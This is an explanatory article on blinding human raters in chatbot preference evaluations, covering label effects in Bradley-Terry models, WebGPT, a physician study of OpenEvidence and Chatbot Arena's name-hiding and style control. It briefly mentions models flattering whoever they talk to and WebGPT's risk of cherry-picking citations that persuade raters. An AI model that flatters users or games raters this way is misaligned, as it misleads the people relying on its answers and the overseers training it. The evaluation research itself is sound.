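# Hiding model names, reward scores and draft sources from preference raters

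## What raters are shown and how a label can change a vote

People who build or compare AI chatbots rely on human raters to judge which answers are good. A rater usually reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one or declares a tie. This choice is called a preference vote. Developers use the votes to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a basic three-step recipe: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the chatbot against the reward model's scores. Public leaderboards also use votes to rank finished models.

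A vote should depend only on the two answers. But the rater may also know which company's model wrote an answer, what score a machine gave it, or that it began as a draft by a model that was helping the rater. Blinding means keeping such information from raters. The idea comes from drug trials, where patients and doctors often do not know who received the drug, because knowing alone can change what they report.

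### One task, from prompt to vote

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site that the French government runs for comparing chatbots. A visitor types any prompt or reuses one of the site's suggestions, which account for less than 6% of queries. Two models reply side by side, with nothing to identify either. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages, and vote for the conversation they prefer. The site reveals the models' names only after this feedback, along with a description of each model and an estimate of the energy it used. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes. Such sites are called arenas, and the best known, Chatbot Arena (now Arena), also hides names until the vote.

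Paid or expert raters do a similar task but see more material. In *FigmaEval*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare app designs that AI agents had made in Figma, a design program. The designers saw the brief, matching screenshots and the editable files. The interface hid the models' names and the automated judges' scores, and it randomised which design appeared on the left.

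In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) favour comparing pairs of answers over marking each one out of ten because it is hard to hold a crowd of users to one grading standard and much easier to ask them which answer is better. The exact question varies. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale without ties. Even the eight-point answers became plain wins and losses before training.

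A rater only has to prefer one answer to the other, so the winner may be bad or even incorrect. Lambert shows two ChatGPT answers so similar in content that a choice between them is mostly noise. In a pair like that, almost anything else on the screen could decide the vote.

### Names, scores and drafts

Most blinded comparisons aim to hide the model's name. The name can leak through a label, or through the answer itself if a user asks the model who made it. Chiang and colleagues therefore filter out conversations that contain words such as "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI" or "Anthropic". A rater who knows a model's habits may still recognise it from length, tone or heavy use of emoji, which a keyword filter cannot catch.

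Regular users may recognize a slow model by its speed, regardless of the text, and speed can also sway a vote without identifying the model. Termignon and colleagues expect faster answers to seem more fluent and reliable. Lambert describes the reverse effect, in which a very fast reply can make a model look less intelligent now that some models reason at length before replying. Correcting for speed afterwards is difficult if the direction of its effect is uncertain, and several platforms remove the difference instead. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows programmers two code suggestions in their editor only once both are ready. *BigCodeArena* (2025) also waits until both programs have finished running. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, keeps the vote buttons locked until both clips have loaded and started to play together.

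Revealing model names after a vote can also weaken the blinding, though less obviously. Copilot Arena tells users which two models they have just compared and lets them view their past votes. This cannot affect the vote already cast, but it gives regular users practice at matching names to styles, which presumably helps them identify the models in later comparisons.

A reward score is the number a reward model gives to an answer. An interface reveals it most plainly by printing it beside the text. Sorting answers from highest score to lowest, or highlighting a suggested winner, also shows raters which answer scored higher, even if no number appears. Raters can also guess the score from the text if they have learned that the reward model gives higher scores to long answers with many headings.

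A model's opinion can also reach raters in a less explicit form than a score. The annotation screen in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) shows raters the search query, the candidate answers, some retrieved reference notes, and an analysis of what the searcher wanted, written by the model being trained. The designers sensibly want raters to rely on accurate information rather than hunches, but an answer that fits the model's interpretation of the query starts with an advantage, whether or not that interpretation is right.

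The source of a draft matters when raters write answers with a model's help. A rater might ask an assistant for a draft, edit it, and later have to compare the result with another answer. The rater might favour the draft out of attachment, or mark it down out of distrust of machines. An "AI draft" tag, a visible edit history, or a habit of always placing the draft on the left would reveal its origin. The wording would too, since people remember sentences they have worked on. Hiding the tag would not stop the rater from recognising the draft, so it is probably more reliable to give the comparison to someone else. Lambert raises a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, given that models tend to flatter whoever they are talking to.

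### Turning votes into numbers

The standard tool for both uses of votes is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength *r*, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. A difference in strength of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the probabilities.

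A reward model gives each answer its own score, *r*. As Lambert explains, developers add a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer together. For each vote, training is designed to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13 and the scores change little. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

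In a ranking, each model has a single *r*, and the analyst fits these values to all the votes at once. Leaderboards usually display the result in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. Huang and colleagues give the conversion as 400 × *r* / ln 10 plus a constant, so one unit of *r* equals about 174 points. In their ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,220 points and GPT-6 Astra follows with 1,138. With that gap of 82 points, Opus should win about 62% of their direct comparisons.

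### Adding the label

A label effect is the change in a vote that a stated origin or score causes while the text stays the same. The simplest way to write it down is to add one term:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(quality difference + b)

Here *b* is the pull of A's label. If B carries a label as well, *b* is the difference between the two pulls.

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's famous name gives it an advantage of b = 0.4. A then wins sigmoid(0.4), or about 60% of the votes, whereas blinded raters would split evenly. This advantage equals 0.4 × 174, or about 70 Elo points, which is most of the gap between first and second place in *FigmaEval*. Five models lower in the same table are within 20 points of one another, so a 70-point advantage would lift any of them to the top of that group.

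The same *b* changes fewer votes when one model is much better than the other. With a quality difference of 1, the label raises A's share from 73% to 80%. With a difference of 3, it raises it only from 95% to 97%. A label therefore affects votes most when the models are similar in quality, and these are the comparisons for which people consult a leaderboard.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added similar terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in length between two answers and for their use of headings, bold type and lists. Length had the largest effect. With the added terms, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The researchers caution that the analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better.

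A label term is harder to estimate than a length term. Length varies from one answer to the next, so the votes contain at least some information about its effect. But if raters always see model A's answers under A's name, the fitted strength of A is its quality plus *b*, and more votes cannot separate the two. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, prove something close to this for AI models acting as judges. In a setting with two families of models, a change in the candidates' scores can exactly cancel a change in the judges' favouritism towards their own family, leaving every predicted vote the same. An experiment can measure *b* by showing some raters the answers with the label and others the same answers without it. The difference between the two groups in log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) is *b*.

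### Why shuffling does not help

Almost every platform randomises which answer appears on the left or at the top to guard against position bias, the tendency to favour a place on the screen. This bias can be very strong. Chi and colleagues found that programmers accepted the top suggestion 86% of the time. Accepting it took a simpler keystroke, but the choice does not seem to have been a reflex, since users spent a median of 6 seconds before choosing the top suggestion and 9 seconds before choosing the lower one.

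*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) models position bias with sigmoid(difference + β), where β favours whichever item comes first. This looks just like the label term *b*, but β depends on the slot rather than the answer. If A moves from top to bottom, β starts to favour B, while *b* still applies to A because the label moves with it.

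The table applies this to two equally good answers. It uses a label pull of 0.4 for A and a position pull of 1.8, which is roughly what an 86% preference for the top slot implies.

| | A wins when on top | A wins when below | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias only | 86% | 14% | 50% |
| Label effect only | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 20% | 55% |

Shuffling restores the even split in the first row and does not change the second. In the last row, the label is as strong as before, but A's advantage shrinks from ten percentage points to five. Liu and colleagues explain that when a judge strongly favours one slot, many votes follow the slot whatever the answers contain, so averaging over both orders makes every real difference look smaller. Near equal quality, the shrinkage factor is about 1 − D², where D is the share of votes for the first slot minus the share for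 the second when the answers are equally good. With D = 0.72, as here, a little under half of the effect remains. They tested the factor on AI judges, but the algebra is the same for people. A small label effect in a study that shuffles its answers may therefore be a large one partly hidden by position bias, unless the analyst also fits a position term.

Using one β for all models is a simplification. In an early report on Copilot Arena, Arena found that users accepted suggestions in the top slot 86.7% of the time when they came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85% when they came from Gemini Flash. In the bottom slot, the rates were 23.4% and 12.8%. A fixed position term would keep the log-odds gap between the two models the same in both slots, but the gap is about five times as large in the bottom slot. Perhaps people who bother to consider the lower suggestion compare more carefully.

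### Who else knows the names

Analysts and developers can also know the model names. Huang and colleagues work at SenseTime, and one of the eleven models they ranked was SenseTime's own SenseNova 6.8 Flash. It came seventh by Elo, which hardly suggests favouritism, but hiding names from the designers who voted could not have ruled it out, because other people also make decisions that affect a ranking. Under the *FigmaEval* protocol, for instance, contradictory votes need review before a complete ordering for a task can be released, and a reviewer who can see the names might unintentionally favour one model.

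The choice of formula gives the analyst even more room to be influenced by model names. Li and colleagues open their account of style control by asking why GPT-4o-mini does so well and why Claude ranks so low when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise. The question is reasonable and their method is open to inspection, but only someone who had seen the names could ask it, and the correction moved both models in the expected direction. An analyst who used code names until the formula was final would avoid the doubt about whether the names had influenced it.

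Developers cannot be blinded to their own models, and they can influence votes before any rater sees an answer. They choose which version to enter in an arena, and they can tune it towards whatever raters tend to reward. Termignon and colleagues suspect that longer, more confident and more conversational answers win votes even when the information in them is no better. If so, a developer who trains a model to write that way would gain votes even from raters who don't know which model wrote the answer.

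## Removing citations to hide who wrote an answer: WebGPT and a physician study

An answer that draws on a web search usually lists its sources, and that list can reveal who wrote it. Few Reddit answers include numbered references, so if only one of two answers has them, a rater can guess that a machine wrote it. AI companies also format citations differently, and their models may favour different websites. Removing the citations hides these clues but makes it harder for raters to check whether an answer is true. OpenAI's researchers faced this problem in 2021, as did a group comparing medical chatbots in June 2026.

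### WebGPT's two comparisons

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, that could browse the web. It used text commands to search, open pages, scroll, and copy passages to use as references. It then wrote an answer from those passages, with numbered citations in the text. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The strongest version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that a reward model scored highest.

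The researchers compared this version with two kinds of human answer. The first came from contractors who had used the same browser to write example answers for the model to imitate. Raters preferred the model's answers to the contractors' 56% of the time. Both sets of answers came with references. Following detailed instructions, raters read each answer with its references, judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then gave an overall preference. Most of the intermediate steps were usually optional, but a comparison still took about ten minutes on average. Raters only had to judge whether a claim was common knowledge or had a reliable reference behind it, because the researchers thought that having them research the facts themselves would be difficult and subjective.

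The researchers also compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. For this test, they worried that citations would reveal which answer was the model's, and that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want. They removed every citation and reference from the model's answers and hired new contractors who did not know the detailed instructions. These contractors used a much shorter guide to judge which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would help the person asking more. The model won 69% of these comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win in both tests.

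The short guide does not mention a model or Reddit, so a rater could have noticed two distinct styles without knowing where they came from. But it warns that answers may contain "subtly incorrect or fabricated information", which might have made some raters suspicious. This was a year before ChatGPT, when few people had read much machine-written prose, so the same precautions would probably hide less from raters today.

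### Why the researchers trusted the 56%

Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% more meaningful than the 69%, partly because the blinding was better. They acknowledged that WebGPT's answers differed in style from Reddit answers even without citations. The demonstrators wrote in a style similar to the model's, since the model had learned from their answers. The researchers also left links in some of the Reddit answers and told raters not to open them, which could have counted against those answers.

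The formula from the previous section illustrates how much imperfect blinding could matter. A 69% share corresponds to an advantage of 0.8. If raters recognised the machine's answers and this added 0.4 to the advantage, fully blinded raters would have preferred the model only 60% of the time. If raters distrusted machines and this reduced the advantage by 0.4, the blinded share would have been 77%. The researchers did not measure any such effect, so its size and direction are unknown.

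The WebGPT paper gives other reasons for caution about this comparison. Without references, raters had to check facts with a search engine, and even then some claims take expertise to judge. The short instructions also made it harder to know why a rater had preferred one answer. The model and the Reddit writers also had slightly different tasks. People go to the forum for original, simplified explanations, which the raters' criteria did not reward, and many questions there attract only a few low-effort replies. Some of the model's 69% preference rate may therefore reflect how little work went into the Reddit answers.

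The 13-point gap between the two results does not measure the effect of removing citations, because the opponents, raters and instructions also changed. The researchers did not randomise whether raters saw citations.

Even in the 56% comparison, a rater might have known who wrote an answer. A pool of 56 contractors supplied the project's demonstrations and comparisons, and five of them produced about half of the data. If any contractor did both jobs, they might have had to judge an answer they had written.

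### Four systems in one layout

The physician study of June 2026 did randomise citations. It compared OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors that draws on the medical literature, with the general-purpose models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. 149 practising physicians made 1,156 comparisons of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week that month. They made another 389 comparisons on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty and rated pairs of answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

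The researchers began by making the answers look alike. They collected OpenEvidence's answers through its programming interface, because copying them from the website could have carried over formatting quirks. A custom display then gave both answers the same fonts and layout. This removes the look of a company's website but leaves the model's way of writing. The researchers' sample screen shows two answers about blood tests after weight-loss surgery. One explains much of its advice in full sentences, while the other consists largely of test names with short notes after dashes. The second answer also names Endotext, an online medical textbook, in its prose, a clue that deleting citation markers would not remove.

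For each question, the researchers randomly chose two of the four systems and which answer went on which side. They gave OpenEvidence a higher chance of being chosen so that they could measure its performance more precisely. It appeared in 742 of the 1,156 pairs, while each of the other systems appeared in 508 to 539. The researchers corrected for this imbalance when they averaged the results. They did not tell the physicians which systems were in the study.

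A separate random draw assigned 100 physicians to see plain text and 49 to see text with citations. The researchers decided in advance to use the plain-text group for their main analysis, because citations might reveal the system or influence the ratings directly. Each physician stayed in the same group throughout, so nobody could use citations to learn a system's writing habits and then recognise its plain text.

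The last layer of blinding covered the analysis. The researchers fixed their statistical plan beforehand, and only one statistician had access to the data, in which the systems' identities were scrambled. This largely addresses the concern that an analyst who knows the names might choose a convenient formula. But OpenEvidence may still have been easy to identify, because it appeared in far more pairs than any other system and the analysis had to correct for that, so fixing the plan in advance was probably the stronger protection.

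### What the physicians preferred

The researchers reported each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. In the plain-text group, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy, averaged over its three rivals, was 24.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8). If a fifth of the comparisons had been ties, it would have won about 52% and lost about 28%. Claude and Gemini were close to zero on accuracy, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1.

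OpenEvidence led on every other quality as well, and by more when physicians could see citations:

| OpenEvidence's win difference, in points | Plain text | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 |
| Ease of verification | 26.2 | 59.7 |

The largest number in the plain-text column is for quality of sources, even though those physicians saw no citations. They may have relied on sources mentioned in the answers' prose, or let a good general impression of an answer influence all five ratings. A physician who recognised OpenEvidence and knew its reputation for citing journals could also have given the same ratings.

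It makes sense that citations increased OpenEvidence's lead on sources and ease of verification, because they gave physicians something to judge. The increase of about 21 points on completeness is harder to explain, since adding citations hardly makes the same text a fuller answer. The accuracy lead grew by 11 points, though a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the plausible range at about 1 to 21. A physician might reasonably trust a claim more after seeing a good journal cited for it, but that would explain the increase on accuracy better than the one on completeness.

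Citations may make an answer look better whatever they contain. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted its replies. Some participants saw replies with no citations, and others saw replies with one or five. The researchers added the citations after the chatbot had written its reply, and for some participants they replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions. Even these random citations raised trust, although relevant ones raised it more, and five citations raised it no more than one.

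The other possibility is that physicians could tell from the citations which system they were reading. An experiment on a public arena gives some evidence on part of this question. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that each company's citation style might identify its models. They randomly displayed answers in either the company's own style or a standard one, and found no significant effect on votes or rankings. If many users had been voting based on companies they recognised by citation format, the standard format should have changed the results. But changing the format does not change which websites a model cites, so a doctor who sees an answer built on specialist journals could still infer where it came from.

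### Physicians who did not use OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was larger among physicians who used the product (33.8 points) than among those who had never had an account (22.6), as we would expect if recognition was helping it. These figures combine the plain-text and citation groups, so neither is directly comparable with the main result of 24.7. The 11-point gap is also imprecise, with a plausible range similar to that for the effect of citations on accuracy. On quality of sources, OpenEvidence's lead was nearly the same among users (46.7 points) and non-users (44.3).

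People who had never used the product still preferred its answers by a wide margin, even though they had less chance to learn its style and less reason to be loyal to it. This is good evidence that recognition doesn't explain the whole lead.

But it cannot show that non-users were blind. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of physicians use its product, so many of the others will have seen it on a colleague's screen. They may also have used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at home. A physician who recognised one of these could have guessed that an unfamiliar, more clinical answer came from a specialist tool. OpenEvidence also emailed the study invitations, which might have suggested to some physicians that its product was one of those being compared.

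The larger lead among users does not prove that they recognised OpenEvidence, because prior taste and habit could also widen it. Doctors who like OpenEvidence's way of answering are more likely to become users, and they would prefer the same answers under perfect blinding. Regular use may also teach people to find information quickly in answers with a familiar structure.

To help separate them, the researchers could have asked the physicians which system they thought wrote each answer. Neither the five ratings that physicians gave nor the study's appendix includes this question. With the guesses, the researchers could have checked whether OpenEvidence still led among physicians who guessed wrong or had no idea.

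*MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests an AI system for writing up cases of rare diseases, did include such a question. Thirty-two experienced clinicians each read five pairs of case reports, one by the AI and one from a published article, and said which they thought the AI had written and which was stronger. The researchers counted the clinicians who identified the AI's report in at most three of their five pairs. This standard is lenient, since someone guessing at random would meet it 81% of the time and a clinician who could spot the AI in seven pairs out of ten would still meet it 47% of the time. Pooling all 160 guesses, as a blinding index does, would use more of the information. The interface also lists the authorship question before the quality question, which might encourage clinicians to judge the reports with their guess in mind. Asking for the preference first would avoid that.

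### Who ran the survey, and who answered it

None of the physician study's authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149, or about 1.2% of those contacted, finished. The completion rate was 1.6% among OpenEvidence users and 1.0% among non-users. Blinding cannot correct for differences in who takes part. If doctors who like specialist medical tools were more willing to spend time on the survey, their preferences would favour such tools even if every answer was anonymous.

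The questions may have favoured OpenEvidence too, since doctors had chosen to ask them there. On the HealthBench questions, its accuracy lead was smaller and much less certain, at 14.1 points with an interval from 3.3 to 25.3.

Another blinded study that month reached the opposite result, with general-purpose models beating OpenEvidence. Spichak reports that researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, asked 12 physicians to judge answers to 100 real clinical questions, with three physicians judging each answer. Both groups hid the systems' names, but the New York physicians scored each answer separately instead of comparing pairs, and all came from one institution. Their questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Each group thus took its questions from one competitor's product and found that kind of product better. The choice of questions may have affected these results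 more than any remaining clues to the systems' identities.

### What raters lose with the citations

Nakano and colleagues argued that references made WebGPT's answers easier to judge, because people can decide whether a source supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true, and are more likely to agree about it. When they removed the references for the Reddit comparison, they had to ask raters to do the kind of independent research that their main procedure was designed to avoid. A rater with ten minutes and a search engine may miss a subtle error that the cited page would have revealed.

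How much raters lose when citations are removed depends on whether they would have used them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants received 1,976 replies with at least one citation and checked the citations in only 193 of them, or just under 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check, so participants may have read the sources even less often. Those who did check tended to trust the reply less. For casual voters, then, removing citations takes away a safeguard that most of them weren't using. The same can't be assumed of WebGPT's trained contractors, whose job was to compare claims with references.

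Hiding citations may even remove a source of error. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a randomised experiment on a representative US sample in which links and citations increased trust even when they were wrong or invented. Votes in Search Arena show a similar pattern. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI pipeline to check whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them in about 800 conversations. In their model of votes, citations that supported a claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.27. These are only correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways, but they give little sign that voters distinguished good citations from bad ones.

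The same researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the general chatbot arena, and hid the search version's citations to avoid biasing the vote. Across 544 comparisons, the two versions did about equally well, with 45% ties. But users preferred the version with search on questions asking for a specific fact. Precise names, dates and figures apparently swayed voters even without links, though an invented figure stated confidently might have looked just as good to a voter who didn't check it.

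A model cannot learn to cite well from the votes of raters who never see its citations. But showing citations during training rewards the model for picking references that raters find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence. Nakano and colleagues warned about this cherry-picking and expected it to get worse as models became more capable.

Sometimes a study can hide which system wrote an answer and still show raters the evidence. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes a small test in which two researchers compared 50 pairs of AI-written summaries of hospital stays without seeing the systems' names or the automated scores. They saw the same evidence for both summaries, so it could not identify either system. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient to decide.

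This is harder when each system searches the web for itself. An evaluator could combine the sources from both answers into one list in a standard format, so that raters could check any claim without seeing which system had found which page. But raters then couldn't credit a system for finding good sources, which is part of a search tool's purpose. Alternatively, one group could vote on plain text while another checks each answer's claims against its own citations. The checkers might recognise the system, but judging whether a page supports a sentence leaves less room for favouritism than giving a general preference.

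Evaluators may remove features that users value. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, says OpenEvidence gives him better answers partly because its layout suits clinicians and it provides references. The plain-text group saw neither the layout nor the references, so their ratings reflect the quality of OpenEvidence's text better than the whole product's usefulness to a doctor.

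## Chatbot Arena: names hidden until the vote

Chatbot Arena hides only the model's name. It leaves each answer's formatting in place and tries to correct for it when calculating the ranking. LMSYS, a research organisation, opened the site in 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

### From prompt to reveal

In battle mode, the main mode, a visitor types a prompt and the site draws two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before picking a winner, declaring a tie or pressing a button marked "both are bad". Arena's *How It Works* explains that after the vote, the site reveals the names and the visitor can continue the conversation or start a new one.

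Chiang and colleagues supplied no prompts because they thought a free service with no set questions would attract people and produce realistic requests. Letting visitors write their own prompts also makes blinding harder, because they can ask a favourite test question whose answers they have already seen with model names attached.

In the 2024 design, the more another vote on a pair of models would reduce uncertainty, the more often the site chose that pair. Other things being equal, a pair with 100 votes was about 30 times as likely to be chosen as one with 1,000. To keep this from distorting the ranking, the researchers weighted each vote in inverse proportion to its pair's chance of selection. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, typically gives publicly available models equal chances of selection, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall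 user experience". It also requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available.

### When a conversation gives the name away

The original keyword filter presumably discarded some harmless conversations along with the leaks, such as a request to summarise news about OpenAI. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site strengthened its leak detection in July 2025. A language model now labels a conversation as an identity leak if the user directly tries to extract details about the model, for example by asking "What is your name?" Arena drops these conversations and any associated with them. Fewer than 4% of votes get the label. In January 2026 Arena began applying the filter more consistently, as part of a larger repair of its data processing, and the rankings changed very little.

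The keyword filter looked for a name, whereas the newer one looks for a question about identity. The published definition of a leak would not cover a model that mentions its maker without being asked, or a voter's favourite test question that has nothing to do with identity. Arena limits how many votes it keeps on very common prompts, but one person's private test would rarely be common enough to reach that limit.

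### Votes cast with the names visible

Arena also has a Side by Side mode, in which users choose two models and see their names throughout. Arena's *FAQ* states that these votes do not affect the rankings, although the site keeps them for research. When voting for Arena's video leaderboards took place on the chat platform Discord, the models' names appeared after two people had voted on a pair of clips, so Arena ignored all later votes on that pair.

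Other arenas have copied the separation. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes a site for images and video that has both anonymous and named battles and does not count a vote if a model's identity comes out during the interaction. *3DGen-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site for 3D objects where visitors rate each pair on five qualities and learn the models' names only after the fifth rating. Showing the names after the first rating could influence the other four.

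Arena therefore has votes on many of the same models with and without names, but no one appears to have published a comparison of them to look for a label effect. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because people in Side by Side mode choose which models to compare. Someone who picks Claude may already like Claude, and may ask the kind of question it answers well. A difference between the two modes would combine the effect of the name with differences in users and prompts.

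Arena could avoid this by showing the names before the vote in a small random share of ordinary battles and leaving those votes out of the ranking. For two equally good models, 800 decisive votes with names and 800 without would measure the label effect *b* with a standard error of about 0.1, or 17 Elo points. The site has enough traffic for this. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) put traffic at more than 5,800 battles a day in the summer of 2024.

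Without such an experiment, it is hard to interpret users' disagreements with the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison became suspicious of the arena partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he preferred for daily use, ranked only 20th. The voters may have undervalued the model, Willison may have overvalued it because he knew which model he was using, or both.

### What the reveal teaches regular voters

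The reveal gives voters practice at recognising models, as it does on Copilot Arena, but most people vote too rarely to learn much. The log that Chen and colleagues analysed contains an average of under four votes per voter, though a small group votes far more often. Among votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, the 6% of voters who were active for at least a month cast 29% of the votes, and the most active 1% cast 22%. These figures are approximate because the log identifies voters by network address, so an office may count as one voter and a person with a laptop and a phone as two.

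If regular voters learned to recognise the strongest models and voted for them by reputation, those models should have won a growing share of decisive votes. Chen and colleagues found no such trend in 2024. Their 95% interval for the change over about seven months runs from −1.9 to 1.9 percentage points. This is weak evidence against widespread voting by reputation, because voters with different favourite companies could cancel one another out and newcomers kept diluting the experienced group. The measure of which model was stronger also came from the votes, so it would already include any constant advantage from reputation.

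Voters became harder to please. On the same unchanged pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose when the researchers compared each voter's votes only with that voter's earlier ones. Hiding names doesn't prevent this drift, and researchers who compared blinded votes from one year with named votes from another could mistake the drift for an effect of showing names.

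The reveal can also affect later votes in the same conversation. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from April to July 2025, when the site introduced a new interface. After each vote and reveal, this interface draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. The voter then knows which model wrote the earlier answer and can compare the new ones with it. About 70% of votes were the first in their conversation. The other 30% came from people who had already seen at least one pair of names, and one conversation contained 118 votes.

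Gemini models did worse in these later votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less between the first and second vote when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. LMArena suggested that Gemini models perform better when they continue from Gemini's own text. The published results also fit two other explanations. Someone who has just chosen a Gemini answer has shown a taste for its style and may well choose it again. Some voters may also recognise Gemini's style in the next battle and vote for it out of loyalty.

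A newer feature raises the same problem more directly. In direct chat, a user talks to one model they chose by name. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn, unnamed models. According to its help page, the user returns to direct chat afterward. Arena noticed that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used in the earlier turns. When it began counting these votes in May, it added a term for this advantage to the Bradley-Terry formula.

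The term is a sensible precaution, and Arena can use it without knowing why the advantage exists. But it removes only the average advantage, so if users are more loyal to one company than to another, some of that difference will remain in the models' scores. We also can't infer from the size of the term how much of the advantage comes from recognition, since users who chose a company's model probably liked its answers to begin with.

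### Models under code names

Some models in the arena have not been released. LMSYS (2024) set out the first rules for testing them that March. Today Arena gives each unreleased model its own code name and collects at least 1,000 votes on it unless the company withdraws the model. Arena then shares the results privately with the company and removes the model from the site. If the company later releases the model, the score can appear on the leaderboard under the official name.

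A code name hides the company even after the vote, so voters cannot learn from the reveal whose style they have just seen. But the code name stays the same throughout the test, so regular voters can learn the model's habits, compare notes and guess who made it. They can also ask the model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 64 private models by asking "Who are you?" and failed to identify another 14, including ones with the code names kiwi, maxwell and luca. Arena discards votes from conversations like these, but the user still knows the answer, and their later votes on the same code name will count if they don't ask again.

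A code name can even become a brand. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Preview was better known as "nano-banana", and Google kept the nickname for later models. In September 2025 Arena reported that nano-banana had brought in so much traffic that people were requesting images in a part of the site that could not produce them, and Arena had to filter out those votes. Visitors who come to the site looking for a particular model are already trying to recognise it.

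Later that month, Arena began marking scores from votes on unreleased models as preliminary until it had collected enough votes after the release. This also makes it possible to compare a model's scores before and after release, which nobody seems to have done. Before the release, few voters could connect the model's style to a familiar product. Afterwards, voters see its real name once they have voted, and many people use it elsewhere. A jump in its score could be a sign of recognition, but it could also come from changes in the questions and the voters when the model launches.

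### Correcting for length and formatting

Since August 2024, Arena has been able to adjust its rankings with the terms for length, headings, lists and bold type that Li and colleagues added to the Bradley-Terry formula. It calls this style control. With *r* for a model's strength, as before, the full formula is:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each *z* measures how the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. For length, the analyst divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, then normalises the result. A difference of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore counts for much more when both answers are short. Before normalisation, it gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

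The analyst fits the strengths and the weights together. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the weight for length rises, and models that write long answers lose some of the credit for their wins. In LMSYS's original post, *Does style matter?* (2024), the weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of *z* is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 56% of the time. That is an advantage of 43 Elo points, compared with about 5 for lists.

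The correction moved some models a long way:

| Overall rank | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

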